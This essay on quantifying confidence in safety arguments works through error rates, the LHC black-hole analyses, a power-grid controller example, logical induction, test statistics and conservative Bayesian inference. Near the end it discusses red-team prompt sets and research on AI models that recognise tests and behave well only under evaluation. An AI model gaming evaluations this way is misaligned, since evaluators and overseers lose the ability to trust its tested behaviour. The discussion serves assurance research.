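To estimate the chance that an argument is sound, Ord and colleagues divide it into a theory, a model and a calculation. If the question is whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity, the model is the relevant bodies and their positions, speeds and masses, and the calculation uses both to work out the probability of an impact. The theory and the model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. Newton's mechanics is far too inaccurate for electrons in atoms but adequate for many other purposes.

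P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, if the theory is) × P(calculation correct)

Each part has failed in serious work. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, using a theory that left out radioactive heat, which nobody had discovered yet. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear bomb tested in 1954, understood the physics, but their model ignored the contribution of lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

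The formula treats mistakes in the calculation as independent of the other two kinds, which is doubtful if one hurried team did all the work. It also has no term for errors in the specification, because everybody agrees on what destroying the Earth would mean. For an AI system, the assessor should also multiply by the chance that the formal statement means what people think it means.

Ord and colleagues collected what evidence they could about how often people make such errors:

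| What researchers counted | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers that journals retracted | 0.006% |
| The same, estimated as if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones | 0.1% to 1% |
| Wrong doses among drugs given in hospitals | 1% to 2% |
| Statistical results in papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | about 11% |
| Spreadsheets in real use | about 88% |

They infer from the hospital figure that a one in a thousand chance of a mistake in a simple calculation "does not seem unreasonable". Risk assessors probably have more time than hospital staff to check their arithmetic, but they are unlikely to be many orders of magnitude more reliable.

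These rates differ so much partly because they measure different things. A spreadsheet with one wrong cell may still give nearly the right total, while journals usually retract a paper only for something serious. From this evidence, the grid operator can conclude that flawed arguments are far more common than one in a billion, but can't determine whether the vendor's argument has a 3% or a 6% chance of being flawed.

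### The Large Hadron Collider

In 2008 physicists at CERN were preparing to start the Large Hadron Collider, which would smash protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Some people feared that the collisions could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

The RHIC, an older American collider, had raised a similar fear about "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause such collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars. An influential 1999 analysis used this argument to put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each of its roughly 30 steps had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times that limit.

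In 2005, when the RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. Nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, so people would find that the Earth had survived even in a universe where such disasters were common. Their corrected analysis still supported the reassuring conclusion and put an even tighter upper limit on the risk, below one in a trillion per year.

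The main analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, gave no probability and concluded that there was no significant risk. It used three arguments, each of which applied if the one before it failed:

1. Several physical theories imply that the black holes would evaporate almost at once.
2. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then already have left such black holes inside the Earth, which has survived.
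3. If they neither evaporated nor kept a charge, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, though no physicist had published such an estimate. A figure that small can only be the chance of disaster assuming that the argument is sound, because any argument about new physics has a greater chance than that of being wrong.

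Ord and colleagues praised the layered analysis but worked out how reliable it would have to be. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the chance of disaster could be at most 1,000 in 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in ten million. They granted, for the sake of argument, that the safety case had only a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw. To stay within the limit, the chance of disaster if the case was flawed had to be below 0.15%, and they thought it too bold to assume this without a substantial argument.

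They were right that somebody should have made that argument, but it may be easier to make than they suggest. Even if the safety case is flawed, a disaster would require the collider to produce black holes that survive, lose their charge and grow quickly. If each of these four conditions has an independent 10% chance of being true, the chance of all four is 0.01%. That figure may be too low, because a single surprise in physics could make several of them true together, but it is 15 times below the limit. They stressed that their numbers were only illustrative, and concluded that the existing report should not be treated as final.

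### The grid operator's figure

For the power lines, say that engineers who have reviewed the vendor's argument think there is a 3% chance that it is unsound. They also think that if it is unsound, there is a 20% chance of an overload during the year. The operator's doubt is then

0.000001 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.03 ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. Confidence is 99.4%, just above the 99% target, and switching the controller on gains 4 million on average. If the chance that the argument is unsound were 6% instead of 3%, confidence would be 98.8% and switching it on would lose 2 million on average.

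The vendor's one in a million hardly matters. If it were one in a billion, confidence would still be 99.4%, and if it were one in a thousand, confidence would be 99.3%. The decision depends on the other two inputs, as this table of the resulting confidence shows:

| Chance the argument is unsound | Overload 5% likely if so | 20% likely | 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.95% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
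| 3% | 99.85% | 99.4% | 98.5% |
| 6% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| 10% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 95.0% |

Dividing the 3% into its parts shows which doubts matter most. The engineers might be 99.9% sure of the theory (the physics of electric current), 97.6% sure of the model of this particular grid, and 99.5% sure of the calculation, including the proof. These multiply to 97.0%, and four-fifths of the doubt is about the grid model. A perfect second check of the proof would raise the operator's confidence only from 99.4% to 99.5%.

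### Where the two figures can come from

Both figures must be based on the same definition of "unsound". If every slip counts, perhaps 30% of such arguments are unsound, but only 2% of those lead to an overload. If only serious flaws count, the figures might be 3% and 20%. Multiplying either pair gives a doubt of 0.6%. An assessor who takes the 30% from a study of slips and the 20% from engineers who were thinking of serious flaws will get 6%, which is ten times too high.

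One way to estimate the first figure is to look at how often comparable arguments have turned out to be wrong. If independent engineers had re-examined 200 earlier grid models and found serious faults in six, 3% would be a fair starting point. But with so few faults, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. Even a review this large, which hardly anyone carries out, would leave the operator unsure whether they had met the target.

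The assessor then adjusts the starting point for what is known about this vendor. In *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), a task force of nuclear regulators and their technical advisers from nine countries holds that assessors can't judge software only by checking and testing the finished code, and also need evidence about how the developers worked and how competent the staff are. The task force thinks its positions also apply to AI in nuclear plants. Such evidence can't show that a particular proof is right, but if a vendor's last three grid models needed corrections, the assessor should assume a higher than average chance of error.

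For the second figure, the operator can use how often similar controllers without a proof overload a line in their first year. This is roughly what they would expect if the vendor had never offered the argument. It may be too high, because an argument with one flaw can still rule out most kinds of failure. The strange-matter analysis's conclusion held even though the analysis was unsound. But a flaw may also be a sign that the vendor was careless elsewhere, in which case the figure could be too low.

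When there are no useful records, the figures have to come from experts. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect expert judgement to remain necessary in assessing software, because much of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about public risks. Experts' probabilities are often imprecise and contested, but decision-makers have to use them when doing nothing is also a choice.

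If the operator asks engineers "Is this argument sound?", they will tend to say yes. It is better to ask each engineer separately, before they have heard one another's answers, how many out of 100 arguments that looked as good as this one would turn out to have a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues warn that people who hope for a result tend to build models that produce it, whether they are advocates hoping to find safety or protesters hoping to find danger. So the vendor's own engineers should explain the argument but not supply the 3% estimate.

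### Why errors found so far are not an error rate

Records of corrections are easy to misread. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts containing results by an unreleased AI model. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The share withdrawn, 0.4%, isn't the chance that one of these manuscripts is wrong.

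OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 more, the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026). The revisions ranged from repaired proofs and corrected statements to an outdated citation. The number of errors is therefore one, three or 17, depending on whether we count the sign error alone, the manuscripts withdrawn, or all the manuscripts withdrawn or revised.

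More importantly, the count covers only the serious errors people had found within days. The true rate would be 0.4% if they had found them all and 4% if they had found a tenth, and it is impossible to tell from the count alone which is closer. The difference can be large: allowing for uneven scrutiny raised the retraction rate between 16 and 160 times.

Two independent reviews can give a rough estimate of how many errors remain unfound. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors in a set of manuscripts and another finds 10, with six in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so the second reviewer's 10 are presumably about half of all the errors, which suggests a total of about 20. Together they found 16, leaving about four. The number remaining is probably higher, because both reviewers will have noticed the obvious errors and may both have missed the subtle ones.

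About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for the proof checker Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had any. This is weak evidence that the code helps, and there are much better reasons to trust a proof that Lean has checked. Since 55% of the manuscripts had no code, a single error placed at random would more likely than not have landed among them.

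Readers still have to find out what Lean checked. Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, and some of that code proves intermediate results. For many of the manuscripts, nobody had yet systematically confirmed that the formal statement matched the paper and that the code ran, though the post gives no reason to expect failures. Even if all the code were correct, an assessor who treated all 290 main theorems as checked would be wrong to do so in about 13% of cases.

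A successful proof can itself be evidence that the formal statement is right. An AI system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions take about 5,600 lines, and Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence for them is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and therefore unprovable. A successful proof is weaker evidence for the grid operator, because the proof becomes easier if the vendor's specification accidentally ignores brief overloads.

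### Giving probabilities to logical facts

The operator's sum uses probability theory, but the standard version of that theory does not allow a 0.5% chance of a mistake in the proof. The text of the proof is fixed, so either every step follows or some step does not. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates the difficulty with the 87,653rd digit of π. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If that digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because every statement implies every mathematical truth. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated it. The same reasoning gives every theorem a probability of one, so the standard theory can express the operator's model uncertainty but not their logical uncertainty.

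In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the standard rules so that people's probabilities must respect an implication only once they know about it. Until then, someone can reasonably give a 10% probability to a statement that is in fact a theorem. His proposal responds to a common defence of the standard rules, which is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker who doesn't know the digit either cannot tell which bets those are.

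Hacking's rule makes the operator's 0.5% legitimate but still constrains it. If the operator learns that the proof depends on a lemma they consider only 98% likely to be true, and that the proof has no other support, they can't remain 99.5% sure that it is correct. They also have to change the figure when somebody finds a faulty step. But the rule allows any initial probability that is consistent with what the person has worked out.

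Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market in which people can buy shares in mathematical statements. A share pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one by one. They consider the prices reasonable if no trader who uses an efficient strategy and can lose only a limited amount can make unlimited profits. They call a method of setting such prices a *logical inductor*.

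Suppose the market charges 50 cents for "the nth digit of π is a 7", for one large n after another. A trader who keeps selling these shares collects 50 cents per share and pays out a dollar on about one in ten, for an average profit of 40 cents. The condition doesn't allow this to go on forever, so the price has to fall to about 10 cents, which corresponds to a sensible probability for digits that nobody has calculated yet.

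Some statements are never proved or disproved, so prices in a market that paid out only on proof would reflect whether a statement can be proved. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes how logical induction avoids this by valuing a trader's shares according to all the ways of assigning true or false to statements that are consistent with what the slow process has proved so far. One share in a statement and one in its negation are therefore always worth a dollar together, even if nobody can ever settle which is true.

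Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can carry out such a method. Roughly, their algorithm combines a growing number of possible trading strategies into one large trader, limiting how much each strategy can lose. Every day it searches for prices at which that trader can make almost no profit. The resulting probabilities become consistent in the long run and often settle on the right answer well before the slow process reaches a proof.

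No operator could use this algorithm on a real proof. Its guarantees apply in the long run, which may be very long, and its inventors call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". But it offers a justification for a simpler method. When nothing better is available, a good reasoner estimates a statement's probability from how often similar statements have turned out to be true. The operator does this by starting from the error rate of earlier proofs, but still has to judge which proofs count as similar.

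### Doubt about the doubt

The 3% is an estimate and could be wrong. Any estimate of the chance that it is wrong could also be wrong, and so on without end. This seems like a reason to abandon the calculation.

Averaging removes much of the regress. If the engineers think that 1% and 5% are equally likely to be the right figure, the operator should use 3%, and being unsure between them doesn't affect a single decision. But averaging each figure separately understates the doubt if the two rise together. Suppose the second figure is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, and a careless vendor could make both figures worse. The doubt is then equally likely to be 5% × 30% or 1% × 10%, which averages 0.8%, while multiplying the separate averages, 3% × 20%, gives only 0.6%.

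Further layers of doubt also tend to matter less and less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the engineers' whole method was bad, in which case the doubt would be 2%. Total doubt then rises from 0.6% to 0.74%. If there is also a 10% chance that the 2% should have been 7%, that correction gets a weight of only 1%, so it adds another 0.05 percentage points and leaves confidence at about 99.2%.

Ord and colleagues applied the objection to their own paper. Even with a 90% chance that readers should ignore the paper and take safety reports at face value, the report's estimate of one in a billion would still rise to about one in ten million, because a tenth of one in a million is a hundred times larger than one in a billion. They also considered the complaint that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They replied that without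 a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out.

These answers work less well when the total is close to the target. If the doubt under a bad method were 5% instead of 2%, the total would be 1.04% and the operator should leave the controller off, but nobody can estimate that doubt well enough to tell 2% from 5%.

A range should replace a single number when defensible estimates fall on both sides of the target. If careful engineers put the chance of an unsound argument between 2% and 6%, and the chance of an overload in that case between 10% and 30%, confidence lies between 98.2% and 99.8%. Reporting only 99.4% would hide that the decision depends on whose judgement the operator accepts.

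An assessor can also use a range to avoid commitment. An estimate of "somewhere between 50% and 100%" is unlikely to be wrong, but it is too wide to be much help. An operator who can't choose between 2% and 6% can still ask the engineers whether the argument has more than a 5% chance of being unsound. The decision changes at that point, given that an overload is 20% likely if the argument is unsound.

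## How much confidence testing and operating experience can add

The grid operator's engineers could defend any confidence between 98.2% and 99.8%, a range that includes the 99% target. Testing the controller might show whether the target is met. The best possible result is no failures, but a system that passes 500 tests can still fail the next one, so the operator needs to know how much confidence a run without failures adds.

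### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each test with probability *p*, independently of the other tests. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This shrinks as *p* grows, so a clean run counts against high failure rates. To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves standing, statisticians usually look for the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

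When *n* is large, the upper limit is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. This approximation is called the *rule of three*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts that try to draw harmful answers from a model. If a model gives no harmful answers, its harm rate is at most 0.57%, or about one in 174, with 95% confidence. If it gave none on 2,100 prompts, the limit would fall to 0.14%.

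That 95% means only that a model with a harm rate above the limit would produce a clean run less than one time in twenty. It isn't an assessor's confidence in the claim. Suppose an assessor began 95% sure that the rate was 0.6%, and thought that otherwise it was zero. After 520 clean prompts, they should still give the 0.6% rate a probability of about 45%.

### Turning a clean run into confidence

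To update their confidence, the assessor multiplies the odds against the claim by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result if the claim is false divided by its probability if the claim is true. For example, a claim may start out as likely to be false as true, and a clean run may be a tenth as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. A clean run then lowers the odds against the claim to 1 to 10, which raises confidence from 50% to 91%.

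Kaur compares an unacceptable harm rate *p* with half that rate, because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. A clean run of *n* tests then has a likelihood ratio of

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

For 520 prompts and a *p* of 1%, the ratio is about 0.07, which is strong evidence. Finding no harm in the same number of prompts is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. For a *p* of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, which raises an assessor's confidence from 50% to only 56%.

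The number of tests required follows from the confidence target. If releasing an unsafe model costs 100 times as much as delaying a safe one, the target is 100/101, or about 99%. An assessor who starts from even odds therefore needs a ratio of 1/100:

| Unacceptable harm rate | Acceptable harm rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 92,097 |

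The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, enough for only the first row. Checking a developer's claim that a new model is twice as safe as the old one takes more work, because both models' harm rates are unknown. If the old model's rate is 1%, an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and credits a 1983 paper with the formula for clean runs. Kaur works for the research arm of APIsec, a security company, but the calculations are easy to check. The comparison with half the rate deserves more scrutiny. An assessor who reaches 99% confidence after 915 clean tests has good evidence that the harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, but that still means one harmful answer in 200. If the comparison were between a 1% rate and no harm at all, 459 clean tests would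 be enough.

A single failure can also be weaker evidence of a high harm rate than it seems. One harmful answer in 520 would still favour a harm rate of 0.5% over 1%, because a rate of 1% should have produced about five. But the failure does prove that the model can produce the harm, a possibility that no test without failures can rule out. For some dangers, such as helping to make a biological weapon, that may matter more than the rate.

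Better tests can add more confidence than additional ones. Suppose a team of experts would draw out a dangerous ability 90% of the time if a model had it, and would wrongly report it 10% of the time if the model didn't. If the team finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 1/9. Matching that would take about 4,400 fixed prompts if the unacceptable harm rate were 0.1%. But the team's campaign counts as one test, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. To learn the 90% figure, the team has to try its methods on a model known to have the ability. Developers routinely build such models, according to Kaur, but almost none report how often their testers succeed on them.

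### Why tests alone can't show very high reliability

By the rule of three, showing that an aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours of operation without a failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written at NASA in 1993, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, between failures. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years on average to produce one failure, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

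Another approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, removing six bugs from a program brought its chance of failure below one in 1,000 per input. If the trend continued, 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met the aviation target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing would take about 16 months. The power-line controller might qualify, since it switches lines far less often than a flight computer moves a rudder. But testing it that fast means simulating the grid, and a simulation built on the vendor's figures, which are the main source of the operator's doubt, repeats any mistake in them.

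Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone should expect of a program if all they know is that it has run for a time *t₀* without failing. With one standard way of representing complete ignorance, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for a year without failure therefore has a 50% chance of running another year without failure. To be 99% confident of a failure-free year, the grid operator would first need 99 failure-free years.

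A development method's past successes add only limited confidence in its next product. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, someone with no other information should give the next attempt a probability of success of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, assuming the new product is similar to the old ones. They concluded that high confidence requires strong beliefs before testing starts, and that those beliefs need a scientific foundation.

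### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors can say before testing software how likely each possible failure rate is, including rates too low for anyone to have observed. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only the few beliefs they can defend. It takes every assignment of probabilities to failure rates that fits those beliefs, updates each one on the test results, and gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

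Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, developed a version that needs just one belief. The assessor supplies a probability *P* that the system has no relevant fault, meaning none that could make it break its safety requirements in the intended use. If there is a fault, it causes a failure with some unknown probability *q* on each use. After *n* clean uses, the chance of *m* more is

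[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The assessor doesn't have to estimate *q* and can instead use the value that gives the worst prediction for the next *m* uses. That value is intermediate, because a fault with a large *q* would almost certainly have shown itself already, and one with a tiny *q* would probably stay hidden for the next *m* uses too. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that a more complicated belief about the faulty case can't give a worse prediction.

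For the power lines, the proof can supply *P*. The engineers give the vendor's argument a 97% chance of being sound, and if it is sound there will be practically no overloads. Before any trial, the worst case is therefore 97% confidence. Now suppose the controller proposes commands on the real grid for a year, and engineers check each one before it takes effect and find none that would overload a line. For a second year, the worst fault is one that has about a 50% chance of staying hidden in any given year. The remaining doubt is the chance that such a fault exists and stays hidden in the first year but not the second, given a clean first year:

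0.03 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.97 + 0.03 × 0.5) ≈ 0.0076

Confidence is now 99.2%, which meets the target. The operator reached this figure without using the engineers' other estimate, that an unsound argument would lead to an overload 20% of the time. If the operator trusts that estimate, their confidence was already 99.4% before the clean year, and the year raises it only to 99.5%, because even an unsound argument would probably not have led to an overload in that time.

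The same formula gives the lowest defensible confidence in a clean year for other starting points. For comparison, the second column shows the result when starting from complete ignorance.

| Clean operation so far | Complete ignorance | P = 50% | P = 90% | P = 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% | 90% | 97% |
| 3 months | 20% | 67% | 94.5% | 98.4% |
| 1 year | 50% | 83% | 97.4% | 99.2% |
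| 3 years | 75% | 92% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| 10 years | 91% | 97% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

An operator who starts at 97% confidence needs about eight months without a failure to reach the target, while one who starts at 90% needs more than three years. Work on the proof can therefore save a lot of testing. It also fits the method well, because the worst-case *q* accounts for Littlewood and Strigini's objection that knowing a proof is wrong doesn't show whether the system fails often or hardly ever.

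The 97% still needs support. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest using the share of faults that the verification usually catches, as well as the record of earlier products. Nobody can be certain that the earlier products had no faults, so the two also describe a version in which the good case is a very low failure rate instead of zero. They acknowledge that few organisations keep the records this requires.

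Assessors often try to be cautious by choosing a full set of beliefs that looks pessimistic, but Strigini and Povyakalo warn that this can make the result too optimistic. An assessor might assume that, if there is a fault, every value of *q* from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so that a faulty system fails half the time on average. A few uses without failure then rule out nearly all the bad cases. If the controller gave 1,000 commands a year and *P* were 97%, one year without failure would put the chance of a failure in the next year at about 0.0015%, roughly 1/500 of the worst case.

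*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves a more general problem, in which the assessor gives probabilities for several ranges of failure rate and the system may have failed some tests. In one example, an assessor who thinks every failure rate equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free uses to be 99% confident that the next 46 will also be failure-free. If the assessor can defend only the probabilities this belief gives to rates below one in a million, above one in 10,000, and in between, the number needed rises by more than 42,000, to 46,861, because the assessor no longer assumes without evidence that all rates within each range are equally likely.

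### What one failure does

In the simple version of the method, a single failure reduces the worst-case confidence to zero. The failure proves that there is a fault, and the assessor had no other belief about the system, so the worst case is a system that fails almost every time. Strigini and Povyakalo think this result is right, even though it looks absurd for a controller that has given thousands of good commands, because a product reputed to be practically faultless loses the basis for that reputation when it fails. The normal response is to withdraw the product and fix the fault, which makes it a new product with a new starting probability.

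An assessor can keep some confidence after a failure only if they already had evidence that the system was very reliable, even if imperfect. That evidence also limits how far confidence can recover. By Salako and Muhammad's formula, if the earlier evidence showed only that the failure rate was below one in 1,000, the assessor's confidence that the next 46 uses would be free of failure could never rise above 95.5%, however long the system then ran without failing.

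Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that, after a fault is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to restart the count from zero. A fix can fail to work or introduce a worse fault. Under this assumption, one failure raises the total for the assessor who needed 4,602 clean uses to 9,229.

### Building confidence from early operation

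The worst-case calculation is much more useful for the near future than for a system's whole life. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, use it to work out how much longer a developer can operate the system before the risk of an accident passes an agreed limit. They call this period the *confidence horizon*, and each stretch of safe operation extends it.

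A developer of self-driving vehicles might be 90% sure that its vehicles have no relevant fault, and willing to accept a 5% risk of an accident. After a million miles without an accident, the formula allows about three million more. If those are also free of accidents, the total of four million allows about another 12 million. A fleet of constant size would take three months to drive three times its first month's mileage, but a fleet three times as large would take one. Bishop and colleagues point out that the horizon therefore lengthens more slowly in calendar time when a fleet is growing. For the first million miles, the developer has no driving record to rely on, and the risk of an accident could be as high as 10%.

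Showing that the vehicles are safer than human drivers over the long run is much harder. American drivers have about one fatality per 100 million miles. Under ordinary statistics, an assessor would need 275 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that a vehicle does no worse. Bishop and colleagues report that 69 million would be enough for someone already 90% sure that the vehicles were 100 times safer than the target. That reduces the driving by three-quarters, but the assessor needs a good reason for being 90% sure beforehand.

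The same approach may explain how regulators can reasonably certify aircraft that nobody could test for a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, suggest that about 10,000 hours of testing might be enough if assessors start out 95% confident that the software has no critical faults and initially need assurance for only a few aircraft over a few months. On this account, the work that aviation standards prescribe justifies high confidence that the software has no faults, and operating experience provides the remaining assurance. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed testing the theory by experiment.

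Confidence still builds slowly. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) consider assessors who are 80% sure that a system's chance of an accident is at most one in 100,000 per use. The assessors need 1,000 uses without an accident before they can put the worst-case risk on the next use at one in 10,000. As with the vendor's figure of one in a million, starting with a risk lower than one in 100,000 would make almost no difference at this stage.

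### Where the sums fail for AI systems

These calculations all assume that the tests resemble later use, and most also assume that the tests are independent of each other. Prompts for language models often break the second assumption because many are variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur gives a standard rough correction, by which 520 prompts in groups of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much evidence as about 150 independent prompts. The limit on the harm rate then rises from 0.57% to around 2%.

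In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that when tests are related, a long run without failures can eventually lower an assessor's confidence if it wasn't high enough at the start. In some cases, a few failures would have been more reassuring than none.

A simplified example shows how more clean tests can lower confidence. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a system is good, which here means that it fails one test in 10,000 on average and that its tests are independent. The other 1% is the chance that the system is bad, which means that its tests are so alike that it either passes them all or fails them all, with equal probability. One clean test raises confidence that the system is good to 99.5%. After 50,000 clean tests, confidence has fallen to 57%, because a good system should have failed about five times, while a bad one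 has a 50% chance of passing them all. A few isolated failures would have ruled out the bad system. The effect mostly disappears if the assessor also has good reason to think that the system may have no faults, and providing such a reason is another benefit of a proof.

Real use can differ from the tests. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user queries, and found that the prompts in a set were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks. But if a model causes harm only in situations that the tests leave out, no number of clean tests can put an upper limit on how often it causes harm in use. The grid operator has the same problem, because a controller that ran without incident through a year with a mild summer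 has little experience of conditions like the heatwave that worries the engineers.

Evidence from a system's old setting still counts when the system moves to a new one, but it counts for less. In an example about self-driving vehicles, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) starts from 80% confidence. After 200 clean trials in the new setting, confidence rises to 84.4%, and adding 1,000 clean trials from the old setting raises it only to 89.9%. Further trials in the old setting add very little because they don't reduce the assessor's doubt about how well the old results apply to the new setting.

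Models also change, and a clean record is direct evidence only about the version tested. Researchers have extended conservative Bayesian inference to vehicles that change, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), but the assessor must justify assuming that the change was an improvement. This is easier for a corrected line of conventional code than for a retrained network, in which millions of parameters may have changed at once. The grid operator should treat a year's trial of one version of the controller as weak evidence about the next, and should ask for a new proof.

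Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that thinks there is a 50% chance that a coding assistant has harmful aims. If a harmful assistant would misbehave in 1% of tasks, 1,000 clean tests reduce the odds that it is harmful to less than one in 20,000. But if a harmful assistant can tell tests from real use and misbehaves only in real use, the same 1,000 tests leave the odds unchanged, because a harmful assistant is as likely to pass them as a harmless one (a likelihood ratio of 1).

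A system can behave differently under test without consciousness or intent. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced the exhaust fumes. Kovařík and colleagues also describe cases in which language models correctly identified tests. In one, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 noted in its written reasoning that a task looked like a test, and then gave correct answers. That was the right behaviour, but an evaluator can't tell from it what the model would have done if it had thought the task was real. In 2025 models scored only modestly on measures of this awareness, and Kovařík and colleagues expected steady improvement. Models have become far more capable since then, so those scores are no reason to dismiss the problem.

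Testing can add only limited confidence if a dangerous model might recognise the tests. Suppose an assessor thinks such a model would have a 10% chance of recognising them and behaving well throughout. A clean run is then at least a tenth as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, however many tests it includes. An assessor who starts from even odds can't get past 91% confidence that the model is safe. To reach 99%, they would have to reduce the 10% chance to about 1%, which takes tests that are harder to distinguish from real use, or evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour in tests. Records of real use can help if the people who keep them can recognise harm when it happens. Even with the 10% chance unchanged, an assessor who had other good reasons to be 97% confident before the tests could reach 99.7%.

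## Combining the evidence in a safety case

The grid operator may by now have a proof, a review of the vendor's grid model and a year of clean operation. These support the claim in different ways, so the operator has to work out how they fit together. It can do this in a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Claims, evidence and side conditions

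A safety case starts with a top claim and breaks it into subclaims that are easier to support. For the grid, the top claim is that no command will overload a line during the year. It might rest on three subclaims:

- No command overloads a line in the vendor's model.
- No real line carries less than the model assumes.
- The installed controller is the version that the vendor proved safe.

Each subclaim either splits further or rests directly on evidence, such as the proof or measurements of the lines.

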